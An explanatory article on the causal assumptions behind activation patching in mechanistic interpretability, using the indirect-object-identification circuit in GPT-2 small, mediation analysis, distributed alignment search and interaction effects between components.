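# Identification assumptions for locating mechanisms inside neural networks when intervention effects differ across inputs

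## What an intervention on a network measures, and what is inferred from it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Much of the work is localisation, the search for the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. Researchers usually do this with interventions, in which they run the network, replace an internal value (an activation) with its value from a different run, and measure how much the output changes. The output often changes more for some kinds of input than for others, and researchers treat these differences as evidence about which part does what.

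Inferring where a mechanism is located from an intervention's measured effect is valid only under assumptions that the measurement does not test. Statisticians call a causal claim identified when it follows from the data and stated assumptions. If a claim is not identified, collecting more data of the same kind will not settle it.

### A transformer as a causal graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next position. Nearly all the networks in this literature are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and one for its position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions: at each position a head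 computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and writes a weighted mixture of what it reads there. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the content of each position separately. If x is the stream between layers and h the output of a head, layer ℓ computes

z_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + Σ_i h_(ℓ,i)(x_(ℓ−1)), and then x_ℓ = z_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(z_ℓ).

After the last layer, a normalisation step and a matrix multiplication turn the residual stream into logits. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in total.

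Because x_(ℓ−1) enters the sum unchanged, information can always travel around a given head or MLP. A component's bypass is the set of all routes from input to output that go around it.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats a network's computation graph as a complete causal graph. The input is the cause, the distribution over next tokens is the effect, and the components in between are mediators, which are variables that transmit the effect. A component can be anything a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP block, an edge between them or a direction in activation space. The framing comes from medical statistics. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) introduces it with the example of a drug that affects a patient's outcome directly and also leads the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effect. The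 aspirin is a mediator in this example, and the paper treats neurons and heads in the same way.

### The running example and its two prompts

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). John is the subject (S), and S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of his name. The researchers made the prompts by filling 15 templates with names, places and objects. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, each one token long so that positions line up across prompts.

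Every template exists in two orders. The prompt above is in ABBA order, so called because the names in the completed sentence run Mary, John, John, Mary. Swapping the first two names gives the BABA order, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is still Mary, but her name now comes second. ABBA prompts and BABA prompts are two input classes, which are sets of inputs that share a property fixed before the model runs.

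Wang and colleagues measured the model's output by the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to predict a name at this point, cancels out. Across 100,000 prompts the mean difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of roughly 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John", and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

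A patching experiment also needs a corrupted prompt, which matches the clean one except that the relevant information is missing or different. For IOI, the usual corrupted prompt has three unrelated names: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name repeats, so it doesn't indicate which person is the recipient.

### Activation patching in two directions

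Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three forward passes:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with its value from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component then recomputes.

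This version, which inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run, is called denoising. In noising, the researcher saves activations from the corrupted run and inserts one of them into a clean run. Denoising measures how much of the behaviour a component restores, and noising measures how much is lost when the component's clean activation is replaced.

Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with a toy circuit whose output depends on two components, A and B. If the output needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If one of the two is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect. A null result from just one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that a component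 plays no role.

Zhang and Nanda divide the denoising effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences to put prompts on a common scale, where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Suppose the corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which also repeats a name, but a different one. A head that detected only whether some name is repeated would have the same activation in both runs, so patching it would change nothing. The three-name prompt repeats no name, so patching with it would reveal the same head. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude more generally that patching results apply to the distribution of prompts used and don't show how the model behaves outside it.

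### The 2022 circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues searched for their circuit by working backwards from the logits. They relied mainly on path patching, a narrower form of the technique in which the replaced activation reaches only a chosen later target, while the other heads keep their original values. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

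| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend to the earlier occurrence of the same name and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by attending to the token after S1, with the help of the previous-token heads |
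| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from the subject |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the prompt, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over some of the copying when the name movers are out of action |

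The researchers found the backup group by accident. To check for missed copies, they knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over three-name prompts built on the same template. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Faithfulness, the standard score for a circuit, uses the same operation. It measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is replaced. With all other heads knocked out, the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. The MLPs stayed in place, so this figure supports the choice of heads but does not show what the MLPs contribute.

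Patching heads one at a time would have missed this structure. Zhang and Nanda tried it on the same task, corrupting each prompt by replacing the repeated subject with the indirect object, and flagged every head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Measuring effects by logit difference, they detected one of the three name movers and neither of the two main duplicate-token heads.

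### Total, direct and indirect effects

The clean input is a, and the corrupted input is a'. M(a) is the activation of component M when the network runs on a, and Y(a) is the output, here the logit difference. Y(a, M(a')) is the output when the network runs on a with M held at the value it takes on a'. The patched run of a noising experiment computes this output, although there may be no ordinary prompt that produces this mixed state.

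The total effect is Y(a) − Y(a'), the change in output when the whole input switches from corrupted to clean. Noising divides it in two:

Y(a) − Y(a') = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] + [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')].

The first bracket is an indirect effect, the part that disappears when M alone reverts to its corrupted state. The second bracket is the rest, a direct effect that reaches the output through the bypass. For example, if the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run 0 and the patched run 2.5, the indirect effect is 1.0 and the direct effect is 2.5.

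Whether an effect counts as "direct" depends on the chosen component. The direct effect that bypasses head 9.9 still passes through dozens of other heads. Wang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the part of a head's effect on the logits that does not pass through any later head.

Denoising gives a different indirect effect, Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), which might be 0.2 or 3 with the same invented clean and corrupted outputs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the noising quantity the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising quantity the pure indirect effect (PIE). It calls the difference between them the interaction effect (INT), because this difference measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

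### Effects on single prompts

In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or does not, and nobody sees the other outcome. Trials therefore estimate averages over groups. The mixed state is even harder to observe, because it would require a patient who takes the drug but takes only as much aspirin as he would have taken without the drug.

A network with fixed weights always returns the same logits for the same input. Researchers can run both prompts in a pair, with and without patching, so they can compute the effect on that pair instead of estimating it. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted text, records two such effects for each example at each layer tested: the logit change from patching the positions where the two prompts differ, and the logit change from patching the rest.

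These individual effects vary a great deal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed them for 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, and for 22 of the 26 circuit heads the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean. This is unsurprising for many of those heads, because their mean is close to zero. But it is also true of name mover 10.0, whose mean effect is 0.82. Its confidence interval of ±0.065 implies a standard deviation of about 1.05, so restoring the head could do nothing or make the answer worse on many prompts.

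Such a spread can't be measurement noise, since repeating a run gives the same number. A researcher may therefore sort prompts into classes and look for the property that explains the variation. But each individual effect is measured on a pair of prompts, one clean and one corrupted. The same clean sentence can give a different value when the corrupted prompt uses three other names, so some of the variation may come from the choice of corrupted prompt.

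### Identification, estimation and validation

Because researchers can perform every run, some claims are identified immediately. One example is the claim that, on ABBA prompts, noising head 9.9 with activations from three-name prompts lowers the mean logit difference by a certain amount. Researchers then only have to estimate that amount, which involves deciding how many prompt pairs to sample and how wide an interval to report around the average.

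The claim that head 9.9 performs a step the model needs for ABBA prompts but not for BABA prompts is about the head's role. The measured difference supports this claim only under assumptions that connect the difference to that role. Testing more prompts would narrow the interval around the measured difference but would not provide support for those assumptions.

Validation is a separate step, in which the researcher tests a finished claim with interventions that were not used to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which typically patches components one by one, from confirmatory patching, which replaces many at once to test a proposed circuit. Faithfulness is a confirmatory test. Wang and colleagues added a harder one, completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike.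 The two did perform alike when the heads removed were random subsets or whole groups. But when the researchers searched specifically for bad cases, they found subsets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. A circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness while the account of how it works remains incomplete.

### Moderators and mediators

A mediator transmits a cause's effect, while a moderator is fixed before the cause acts and changes the size of the effect. Fu and Slough (2024), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms*, give the example of voters after a natural disaster. The disaster may change voters' beliefs about the incumbent's competence, and these new beliefs may change their votes. The new beliefs are the mediator. Voters' prior beliefs are a moderator because they affect how much voters learn from the disaster.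 The mechanism is the underlying process, here learning, which nobody observes directly, and the mediator is its measurable counterpart.

In the IOI task, the order of the names is a candidate moderator, and the activation of an S-inhibition head is a mediator. The two are easy to confuse because the model encodes the order internally. Wang and colleagues swapped the first two names in each prompt, turning ABBA into BABA and the reverse, and patched only the output of the S-inhibition heads from the swapped prompt into the original run. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit, even though the prompt kept its original order and only the heads' encoding of that order had changed. This experiment intervenes on a component because it changes one signal within a single input, whereas sorting prompts by order compares different inputs.

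An effect whose average differs between input classes is a heterogeneous effect. Fu and Slough examined the 2021 volumes of three leading political science journals and found that 56% of the quantitative empirical articles reported heterogeneous effects, and that 82% of those used them as evidence about mechanisms. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) describes this practice as a form of implicit mediation analysis, which researchers use when they cannot measure the mediator. In a network, researchers can always measure the mediator, but inferring mechanisms from heterogeneous effects is still tempting because it takes fewer runs. Measuring a total effect takes two runs per prompt pair, and patching every head of GPT-2 small takes another 144.

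### From differences between classes to claims about mechanisms

Differences between input classes invite three inferences, each of which starts from a different measurement.

One inference uses a difference in the total effect between classes of input to identify an active component. The researcher thinks that a property of the input matters to one component in particular, finds that the total effect varies with that property, and concludes that the component carries part of the effect. *What Changed?* (2022), a study of methods for reducing gender bias in language models, reports the kind of data this inference starts from, giving total effects separately for stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions. It also reports patching results for neurons and heads. Inferring that a component is active from the total effects alone, without patching, requires at least the exclusion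 assumption that the property does not change the part of the effect that bypasses the mechanism of interest.

The IOI study makes a similar inference from the clean output instead of the total effect. Since the circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the indirect object as well ("Mary had a good day"). The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. With a control sentence that repeated the subject instead, the logit difference was 3.64. The drop is consistent with duplicate detection, but it does not show which heads cause it. Wang and colleagues noted that on the new prompts the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their circuit analysis did not cover, and that they did not fully understand the mechanisms involved.

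Another inference starts from a component's own patching effect. If noising a head reduces the model's performance more on ABBA prompts than on BABA prompts, the researcher infers that the head has a role specific to ABBA prompts. This evidence is better because the intervention acts on the component itself. But a patching effect is a change in the final output, which also depends on the rest of the model. A name mover could copy names the same way in both classes while a negative name mover in a later layer offsets more of the copying in one of them. The name mover's measured effect would then differ by class even though its behaviour did not.

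The most ambitious inference compares whole circuits. The researcher runs a separate search on each class, obtains two different lists of heads, and concludes that the model has two mechanisms. This assumes that one mechanism would yield only one list, and the IOI circuit gives reason to doubt that. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup name movers by a 2% threshold that they call arbitrary, and report that the exact choice does not significantly change how the circuit behaves. They also built a smaller circuit without any backup or negative name movers, and it matched the full model's logit difference about as closely as the larger one did. Two quite different lists can therefore have similar faithfulness scores on the same prompts. A transfer test is more informative, because it checks whether the circuit found on ABBA prompts also works on BABA prompts, and the other way round. If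 each circuit does as well on the other class as on its own, the difference between the lists is poor evidence of two mechanisms.

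## Which assumptions of mediation analysis a network satisfies by construction

Causal mediation analysis began with questions about people, such as how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks bypasses high blood pressure, an example used in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland made the question exact by defining the pure direct effect, which is the change in risk if a person quit but kept the blood pressure they would have had as a smoker. Judea Pearl adopted the definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) and renamed it the natural direct effect. The names still cause confusion because Pearl's natural indirect effect is the denoising quantity, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect.

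If a stands for quitting, a' for continuing to smoke and M for blood pressure, the definition requires Y(a, M(a')). Researchers who study people have to infer this mixed outcome from other data, and the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists four assumptions behind Pearl's way of doing so. Three of them require that, after adjusting for measured background variables, there are no confounders of treatment and outcome, treatment and mediator, or mediator and outcome. Confounders are common causes that make two variables move together even when neither affects the other. The fourth assumption, cross-world independence, concerns how outcomes under one treatment relate to mediator values under the other.

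### Randomised treatment

People who quit smoking may also exercise more, and exercise lowers both blood pressure and the risk of a heart attack. A trial assigns people to quit or continue at random, which removes any confounder of the treatment.

The researcher chooses both prompts in a pair and runs them through the same network with fixed weights, so only the prompt can differ between the two runs.

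This guarantee covers only the switch from corrupted to clean within a pair, not comparisons between input classes. Prompts from two templates can differ in length, wording and the distance between the names, and any of these differences might explain why an effect is larger in one class.

### Sequential ignorability

Randomising the treatment does not randomise the mediator. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) proved that the average mediation effect is identified under the assumption of sequential ignorability. This assumption requires the treatment to be as good as random given the measured background variables, and the mediator to be as good as random given the treatment and those variables.

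In the smoking example, the mediator step fails if an unmeasured factor such as diet affects both blood pressure and the heart. Imai and colleagues warn that the assumption may be too strong in many applied settings. They propose a sensitivity analysis to examine how well the findings would hold up if there were an unmeasured confounder.

Components of a network share causes with its output. For example, layer 5 influences a head in layer 9 and also influences the logits through paths that bypass that head. Correlating the head's recorded activation with the logits across many prompts would therefore be confounded in the same way as in a study of people. Patching avoids this problem by overwriting the activation, so earlier layers no longer determine it in that run.

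A network has no hidden variables, because the researcher can read every intermediate value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats a network as a deterministic causal model and contrasts it with weather, brains and economies, whose smallest variables nobody can measure and set exactly.

### The cross-world assumption

Cross-world independence is the assumption that Y(a, m), the outcome under treatment a when the mediator is set to m, is independent of M(a'), the value the mediator would take under the other treatment. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains why this assumption is still needed after two ordinary trials. A trial that sets both smoking (the treatment) and blood pressure (the mediator) gives the distribution of Y(a, m), and a trial that sets only smoking gives the distribution of M(a'). Neither trial shows how Y(a, m) and M(a') are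 related in the same people.

Suppose half of all people would have high blood pressure if they kept smoking. Suppose also that half would have a heart attack if they quit and had high blood pressure, and that nobody would if they quit and had normal blood pressure. The share who would have a heart attack if they quit but had the blood pressure they would have had as smokers is 50% if the two halves are the same people, 25% if being in one half is independent of being in the other, and 0% if the halves do not overlap. Both trials would produce the same figures in all three cases.

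*A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that no physical experiment can ensure that the cross-world independence assumption holds. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) adds that the assumption is also hard to justify from background knowledge, and gives an applied example in which it fails even though the treatment affects no confounder of the mediator and the outcome. One alternative the paper reviews is to report bounds, which would run from 0% to 50% in the invented example.

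In a network, noising computes Y(a, M(a')) for every prompt pair, and the researcher only has to average the results. M(a') and Y(a, m) can be dependent in any way, because the calculation doesn't combine two separately measured distributions. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if it is clear how someone could carry out the intervention, and in a network the patched run carries it out.

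### The recanting witness

Computing Y(a, M(a')) does not show whether the resulting effect belongs to the component alone. In studies of people, this is hard to establish when there is a recanting witness, a variable that lies both on the path of interest and on a route around it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the idea from *Identifiability of path-specific effects*, a 2005 paper by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl.

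Suppose that people who quit smoking gain weight, and that weight raises blood pressure but also strains the heart in other ways. To isolate the path from quitting through weight and blood pressure to a heart attack, weight would have to take its value after quitting when it acts on blood pressure, and the value it would have if the person still smoked when it acts on the heart in other ways. A person has only one weight at a time, so standard experiments cannot recover the effect along that path.

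Every component of a transformer has a recanting witness, because the residual stream it reads from also feeds the path around it. For name mover head 9.9, the witness is the residual stream entering layer 9, which carries the signal from the S-inhibition heads both into head 9.9 and past it to name mover head 10.0 in the next layer.

A researcher can nevertheless hold one part of a network at its value for one input while the rest processes another, which is impossible with a person. Denoising head 9.9 keeps the head's output as it would be on the clean stream and gives the rest of the model the corrupted stream. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, this computes the effect along the head's own path with the bypass blocked. Noising instead corrupts the head's output and leaves the bypass clean.

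Both numbers are exact, and they differ by the interaction effect. Effects in a network can therefore be measured despite the recanting witness, but the researcher has to decide which state of the bypass the claim is about.

### Whether the component is a meaningful unit

Mediation analysis takes its variables as given. Even when a variable has an agreed meaning, as blood pressure does, researchers must assume consistency. In *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020), this means that the outcome when a mediator value is assigned must equal the outcome when the same value arises by itself. The assumption could fail if lowering blood pressure with a drug affected the heart differently from lowering it through diet.

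A network meets the consistency assumption automatically, because later layers respond only to the activation and not to where it came from. This holds for any set of neurons, however arbitrary, so researchers cannot use consistency to decide which components are worth naming.

Suppose a model encodes name order as p and the topic of the sentence as q, and stores them in two neurons, n1 = p + q and n2 = p − q. Patching n1 between two prompts that differ only in name order moves p only halfway to its new value and also shifts q. The meaningful units are directions that combine the two neurons. Geiger and colleagues consider this typical in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers think that features are spread over overlapping sets of neurons.

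Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding such directions. It keeps the model's weights frozen and uses gradient descent to learn a direction along which patching changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* to look for name order in the IOI task. They scored a direction by how often patching along it made GPT-2 small output the name the hypothesis predicted.

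In layer 8, no direction within any single head scored above about 0%. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, both S-inhibition heads, together reached less than 20%, while the output of the whole attention layer reached about 48%. This suggests that name order is spread over several heads. A single head could still carry some of it and score 0%, because the score counts only changed predictions, and a head that supplied a quarter of the signal might never change one.

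### Whether the model could produce the patched value

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis* makes its assumptions only for mediator values that occur under treatment a'. Patching a whole head from a corrupted run uses such a value, because the head produced it on the corrupted prompt. Other common interventions use values that do not meet this condition. The mean ablation used for the 2022 circuit inserts an average over many prompts, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces this activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

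Patching only part of a component can also produce an activation outside the normal range, even if both source activations are natural. Suppose a component's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that every shape contains pairs like this except boxes whose sides line up with the patched coordinates.

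They also compared natural and patched activations for three existing methods: adding the mean difference between two classes, replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rebuilds activations from a few features), and a variant of DAS. With every method, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

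Grant and colleagues stress that such divergence does not by itself make a conclusion wrong. If the patch adds to the activation h a vector v from the null space of the next weight matrix W, then Wv = 0, so W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. The divergence matters when it makes the network do something it does not normally do.

### A patch that opens an unused route

This can happen in a network with only three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden units h1, h2 and h3 have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is h1 + 2·h2. The output therefore equals x and comes entirely from h1. Unit h2 is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always 0 on natural inputs. Unit h3 equals the input but is disconnected from the output.

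Now patch along the direction v = (0, 1, 1)/√2, from an input x' into an input x:

1. The projection of a hidden state on v is x/√2 for the first input and x'/√2 for the second.
2. The patch adds the difference between the projections, (x' − x)/√2, times v. This equals (0, (x' − x)/2, (x' − x)/2).
3. The hidden units become (x, (x' − x)/2, (x + x')/2).
4. The output is x + 2·(x' − x)/2 = x'.

With x = 1 and x' = 5, the patch changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 2, 3) and the output from 1 to 5. It leaves h1 unchanged, although h1 determines the output in every normal run. The output changes because the patch takes the difference between the inputs from h3 and adds half of it to h2, which affects the output. Judged by the output alone, the direction would appear to carry the input perfectly.

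Replacing h2 and h3 completely changes the hidden units to (1, 0, 5) and leaves the output at 1. Patching the whole plane therefore has no effect, even though patching one line within it appears to produce the full effect.

Patching h1 alone gives (5, 0, 1) and the correct output of 5. This state also never occurs on real inputs, where h1 and h3 are always equal, but the mismatch doesn't affect the output because nothing uses h3. So leaving the normal range of activations and opening an unused route are separate problems.

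### The demonstration in GPT-2 small

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) described this problem with a similar toy network and then found it in a real model. They used the IOI task and the layer 8 MLP, which is between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but is not part of the 2022 circuit. The prompts in each pair had the same names in opposite orders, and they patched only at the last token.

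They trained one DAS direction on the MLP's hidden units and another on the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both on prompts with a new sentence template and new names, objects and places. The table gives the average fractional decrease in the logit difference, where 0% means no effect and values above 100% mean that the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the logit difference changed sign.

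| What the researchers patched | Decrease in logit difference | Preferences flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

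Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared once the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. The residual stream direction lost little of its effect in the corresponding test, where the name movers' query weights defined the null space. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with a stronger effect than the original. This suggests that the result depends more on the MLP's place in the network than on anything it learned.

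Makelov and colleagues expect the same pattern wherever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. An MLP typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units and the stream has 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the MLP's output. Much of the information in the stream also appears in the hidden units, including in these disconnected dimensions. Because the output matrix can typically write any direction in the stream, some combination of hidden units will produce whatever signal the later component responds to. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because an earlier component can affect later ones at that position only through the stream.

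### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues published their reply in January 2024, addressing the previous year's preprint. Atticus Geiger, who had developed DAS with colleagues, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it criticises. Wu and colleagues obtained much the same numbers, about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP, but interpreted them differently and rejected the word "illusion". In their view, such directions are facts about the geometry of a network's representations, and interpretability methods should be able to find them.

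Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test that removes the null-space part also rejects correct answers. In the toy network above, the correct direction is h1 alone, or (1, 0, 0), and its part outside the null space of the output weights is (0.2, 0.4, 0). They calculate that patching along this part, from x' = 5 into x = 1, gives an output of only 1.8.

That figure depends on the length of the vector, because the patching formula assumes a direction of length 1 and this one has a length of about 0.45. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling the vector to length 1 would make the shortfall larger, but rescaling removes it. The hidden units become (1.8, 1.6, 1) and the output is 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling and 2.6 without it, so the test cannot pick out the correct direction in either version. This is because a single output number leaves only one direction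 outside the null space, and patching along that direction copies the output. A real MLP writes to hundreds of dimensions, so we can infer little about the results in GPT-2 from the toy calculation.

The objections to the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues interpret a 4% success rate as a failure to find any structure, because the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They add that the fractional decrease can be large when nothing of practical importance has changed. For example, if the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that four heads write the name-order signal and mainly three heads read it, so patching one component rarely flips a prediction.

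Makelov and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts and could often make the model give the other fact's answer, even in layers where patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained and tested on the same pair only needs to produce one fixed answer, and would probably fail on any other fact.

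The two sides dispute terms, but both sets of results imply that the layer-8 MLP does not carry name order when GPT-2 small runs normally. This matters for localisation because a researcher who looked only at the 46.7% would have added the MLP to the circuit.

### Divergent activations in later work

In 2025, Grant and colleagues extended the argument beyond DAS with a small example. A network adds up the outputs of three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if the sum is positive. Each unit outputs 0 when its input is negative. The sums are 0.25 and 0.5 for two natural class-A inputs, and 0 for two natural class-B inputs. Adding the difference between the classes' mean activations to the class-B activations raises the two class-B sums to 0.5 and 0.25, so the network assigns both inputs to class A.

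The patched input that scores 0.25 does so through a unit that a natural class-A input also uses, but the one that scores 0.5 does so only through a unit that is inactive on every natural input. The average score after patching is 0.375, the same as for real class-A inputs, so you can't tell from the average that one of the patched inputs relies on an abnormal mechanism.

In an extended version of the example, the network also receives a context value. With natural activations, no context value below 1 can make it predict an additional class, C. After the patch, activity left over in the normally silent unit makes it predict C once the context value exceeds 0.75. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, because a researcher who tested only lower context values would not notice it. If one input class tends to have higher context values than another, the patch itself can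 create a difference in effects between the two classes that does not reflect any difference in how the model normally handles them.

They recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null space and repeat interventions in different contexts. They also added a penalty to DAS that pulls patched activations towards natural ones with the same intended content. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, directions learned with less divergence also transferred better to classes of input left out of training.

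A smaller divergence lowers the risk of opening an unused route but does not eliminate it. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful from harmless divergence, because whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. For example, a change in the null space of a whole layer does not affect a claim about that layer's output but can invalidate a claim about the layer's individual weights.

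## How interaction between components changes a patching effect

A patch's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model, even when the patch inserts a natural activation and activates no dormant pathway, because later layers combine the component's output with signals that bypass the component. Noising measures the component's effect while those signals are clean, and denoising measures it while they are corrupted. If the signals change more between clean and corrupted runs in one input class than in another, the component's measured effect can differ between the classes even though the component does the same thing in both.

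### Three parts of the total effect

For one component and one pair of prompts, there are four outputs to compare:

| Run | Component | Bypass | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | Y(a) |
| Noised | Corrupted | Clean | Y(a, M(a')) |
| Denoised | Clean | Corrupted | Y(a', M(a)) |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | Y(a') |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues build three quantities from these outputs:

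- The pure indirect effect, PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), is the effect of changing only the component.
- The pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a'), is the effect of changing only the bypass.
- The interaction effect, INT = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a'), is the part of the change that appears only when both change together.

In the sum PIE + INT, the terms Y(a', M(a)) and Y(a') cancel. This leaves Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), which is the natural indirect effect (NIE) that noising measures. Adding the PDE then gives the total effect:

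NIE = PIE + INT, and Y(a) − Y(a') = PIE + PDE + INT.

The effect measured by noising includes the whole interaction, while the effect measured by denoising excludes it. In the earlier numerical example, the corrupted run gave 0 and the NIE was 1.0. If the denoised run gives 0.2, the PIE is 0.2 and the interaction is 0.8, so most of the effect measured by noising depends on a clean bypass. If the denoised run gives 3, the interaction is −2, and noising measures only a third of the effect the component can have by itself.

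### When the interaction vanishes

Let z be the residual stream that the component writes to, and let Ψ(z) be the output that the later layers compute from it. Switching the input from corrupted to clean changes the component's contribution to z by a vector δ_M and the bypass's by δ_B. If z' is the stream in the corrupted run, the streams in the four runs are z', z' + δ_M, z' + δ_B and z' + δ_M + δ_B, which are the corners of a parallelogram.

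The PIE is the change in Ψ along the side from z' to z' + δ_M. The NIE is the change along the opposite side, which starts at z' + δ_B. They can differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M changes between the two sides. Second derivatives measure how slopes change, and integrating them over the parallelogram gives

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ (its matrix of second derivatives) averaged over the parallelogram. The size of the interaction therefore cannot exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in between.

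The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass does not change, or if their effects on the output add. They add whenever the later layers are affine (linear plus a constant). These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because positive curvature in one part of the parallelogram can cancel negative curvature in another. In a transformer, attention weights, MLPs and normalisation all introduce curvature. Even a head in the last layer affects the logits through normalisation.

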